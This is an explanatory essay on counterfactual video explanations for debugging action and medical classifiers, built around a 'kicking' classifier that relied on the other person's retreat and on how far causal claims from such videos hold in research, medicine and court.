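### The "kicking" case

Wang and colleagues used BTTF to look for mistakes in their action classifier. They generated counterfactuals for the target class "kicking", and every video showed someone stepping backwards without kicking.

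Wang and colleagues then looked through the classifier's training clips. In many of the "kicking" clips, one person kicks while another moves back to dodge. They concluded that the classifier had mistaken the dodge for the kick. They present this as the first demonstration that counterfactual videos can be used to debug a video classifier.

The comparison with the training clips makes this more convincing than a strange counterfactual alone would. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many counterfactuals they examined, what share of the training clips contained a dodge, or how often the classifier recognised real kicks.

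| Claim | Evidence in the "kicking" case | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier labels the new clips "kicking" | The classifier's output | Established |
| The whole difference from the originals changed the label | The same classifier labelled both versions | Established |
| The step back changed the label | The step appears in all the counterfactuals described | Likely, but untested on its own |
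| The classifier relies on retreats in general | The result recurred across an unstated number of clips | Plausible |
| It learned this from its training clips | Many "kicking" clips contain a retreat | Plausible, but no retraining |
| Stepping back causes kicks | None | Unsupported |

The generator could account for some of the pattern. If the first frame shows one person standing alone, it may be hard for the generator to add someone for that person to kick. A retreat needs only one person, and the generator's training clips included many retreats. The classifier could therefore also respond to real kicks, even though no kicks appeared in the counterfactuals.

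Real footage would avoid this problem. The researchers could film people backing away when nobody kicks, and people kicking when nobody backs away, and run the classifier on both.

| Label for retreats without a kick | Label for kicks without a retreat | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking | Another action | The classifier relies on the retreat |
| Kicking | Kicking | Either movement is enough |
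| Another action | Kicking | The classifier recognises kicks, and something else changed the labels of the counterfactuals |
| Another action | Another action | The classifier needs both movements, or something else in the original clips |

Using solo kicks for the second test would remove the other person as well as the retreat. If the classifier fails on them, it may need to see two people rather than a retreat. Clips in which the second person stands still while being kicked at would separate these possibilities. The classifier also has to choose one of its 60 classes for every clip, even for a retreat that fits none of them well. "Staggering" is one of the classes, so the test could also check whether the classifier chooses that label instead.

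The strength of the claim also depends on how many clips were tested. If a step back changed the label in all 20 clips of a random sample, it could still fail to change the label in up to about 14% of similar clips, at 95% confidence. The result would apply only to the kinds of people, rooms and cameras in the sample.

Ordinary test accuracy can hide this kind of shortcut because, as Delzer and Bender explain, test data often contain the same misleading correlation as the training data. Suppose 90 of 100 test kicks include a retreat, and the classifier gets all of those right and the other ten wrong. Its accuracy on kicks would be 90%, even though it fails whenever nobody backs away. Averaging the accuracies of the two groups gives 50%. Delzer and Bender also warn that the rare group is often too small to guide the choice of a correction method, so researchers may need to film more kicks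 without retreats.

### Where the classifier learned it

Finding retreats in the training clips doesn't prove that they caused the problem. To test this, the researchers would need to retrain the classifier on clips in which kicks and retreats are no longer connected, for example by adding retreats without kicks and kicks without retreats. They should train several copies on the original clips and several on the balanced ones, because training runs can differ by chance. If the copies trained on the original clips rely on retreats and the others don't, the training data are very probably responsible.

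Correcting a classifier by retraining it gives stronger evidence about what the classifier relied on than about where that reliance came from. Bender and colleagues retrained their railway classifier on counterfactuals that changed the "tracks" component, and its average accuracy across groups rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This supports the claim that the classifier had relied on the view of the track. But new examples can correct that reliance wherever it came from, including the network's earlier training on other images.

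Wang and colleagues' classifier was also pretrained, but on still images from ImageNet. It is therefore more likely to have learned about retreats from the action videos, although it could have learned from the still images to associate certain poses with kicking.

Whether the connection is a "flaw" depends on what the classifier is for. A watermark that happens to appear on pictures of horses has nothing to do with horses, but a retreat is often a real response to a kick, so it's useful evidence when the kicking leg is out of view. The connection becomes a problem when the classifier predicts a kick from a retreat alone. In Bender and colleagues' railway experiment, the first author decided which components counted as shortcuts, and someone would have to make a similar judgement about retreats.

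### Causes in the world

In the "kicking" clips, the kick causes the other person to step back. Changing the step back in the counterfactual video changes the classifier's label, so the label depends on an effect of the kick. Reading the video as a claim about the world would reverse cause and effect, implying that the step back causes the kick.

People make this kind of mistake with written explanations. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) randomly divided 93 people into three groups. The first group considered how various factors relate to salary without hearing about an AI system. The second learned that an AI system that predicts whether someone earns at least £30,000 a year had predicted a low salary for a friend named Tom. The third also received counterfactual explanations, such as that the system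 would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend that Tom make each of nine changes to increase his salary. These ranged from getting an advanced degree to buying expensive clothes or renting a penthouse. People who had read the explanations gave higher ratings than either of the other groups. Seeing the prediction alone made no detectable difference to the ratings.

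The explanations didn't noticeably change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, compared with learning the prediction alone, but they seem to have changed beliefs about what would happen if Tom acted. In a second experiment, with 271 people, a reminder that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes reduced the effect. Tešić and Hahn tested short sentences about salaries, so the results may not carry over fully to video. A realistic clip of a changed face or heart could well be more persuasive than a sentence, so a similar reminder seems sensible.

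Evidence about real causes has to come from outside the classifier. Yu and Ha note that causal counterfactuals about the world require a causal model and assumptions that connect it to the data. In a medical case study, they took six treatment changes that switched their model's prediction to survival and tested each in a separate simulation. Five led to survival and one did not. Even those five results depend on how accurately the simulator represents real patients.

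### The causal language in the papers

Wang and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations aim to reveal causal relationships between input features and model predictions. This accurately describes the aim, which concerns the classifier, not the world. BTTF's videos alone don't reveal these relationships for individual features, since they show only the effect of the whole edit. The claim that they highlight the decisive features a model relies on is stronger, because it also requires evidence from many clips.

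Varshney and colleagues use causal terms more often. They argue that existing methods lack "actionable causal insights" and describe LD-ViCE's counterfactuals as "causally valid". Their results support that description if it means that editing the video changes the model's output, but not if it means that the edits show what causes a sad expression or a weak heartbeat.

The claim that the refinement step isolates causal edits and leaves non-causal regions mostly unchanged is harder to defend. The step selects pixels by how much they changed, not by how much they affected the model. It may therefore keep a large change to a microphone that has no effect and remove a faint change across a cheek that alters the label. Refined face videos also flip the label less often than unrefined ones, which shows that the step removes some changes that matter. "Large edits" would be a more accurate term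 than "causal edits".

Bender and colleagues have better grounds for calling their components causally verified, because they test each one separately across many images. The claim still applies only to the classifier and images they tested, and other features may have changed along with each component.

### What a doctor or a court may infer

A cardiologist who sees an LD-ViCE ultrasound with a target ejection fraction of 35% may conclude that the model estimates roughly that value for this video. If the heart walls move less than in the original, the cardiologist may suspect that the model uses wall movement, and test this on other patients. The video doesn't show how this patient's heart would look if it were failing, or what treatment would change. Compression alone can shift the model's estimate. Varshney and colleagues say that expert validation is essential in medicine.

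Counterfactuals are particularly useful when a model detects nothing abnormal. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* notes that masking can locate the area behind a positive tumour finding, but is less suitable when the model detects no tumour. A counterfactual scan can show what would have led the model to detect one, which may help a doctor judge whether the model responds to realistic signs of disease. The added tumour isn't a prediction that the patient will develop one there.

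In a legal dispute, a counterfactual could help challenge a classifier's output. Suppose a surveillance system labels a clip "kicking", and the person accused of the kick says they only stepped back. If a clip of someone clearly stepping back without kicking gets the same label, the label isn't proof of a kick. Only the original recording and other evidence can show what the accused person did.

A claim that a classifier discriminates needs more evidence than one counterfactual video. An edit that changes a person's apparent skin colour may also change the clothing or background, which could be why the label changed. Editing each feature separately could show whether skin colour alone changed the label in that clip, and tests on many people could show whether this happens generally. Anyone presenting such a clip should state that it is generated, which generator produced it, and how many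 attempts came before it. A single success after hundreds of failures still shows that the label can change, but it is weak evidence that it often does.
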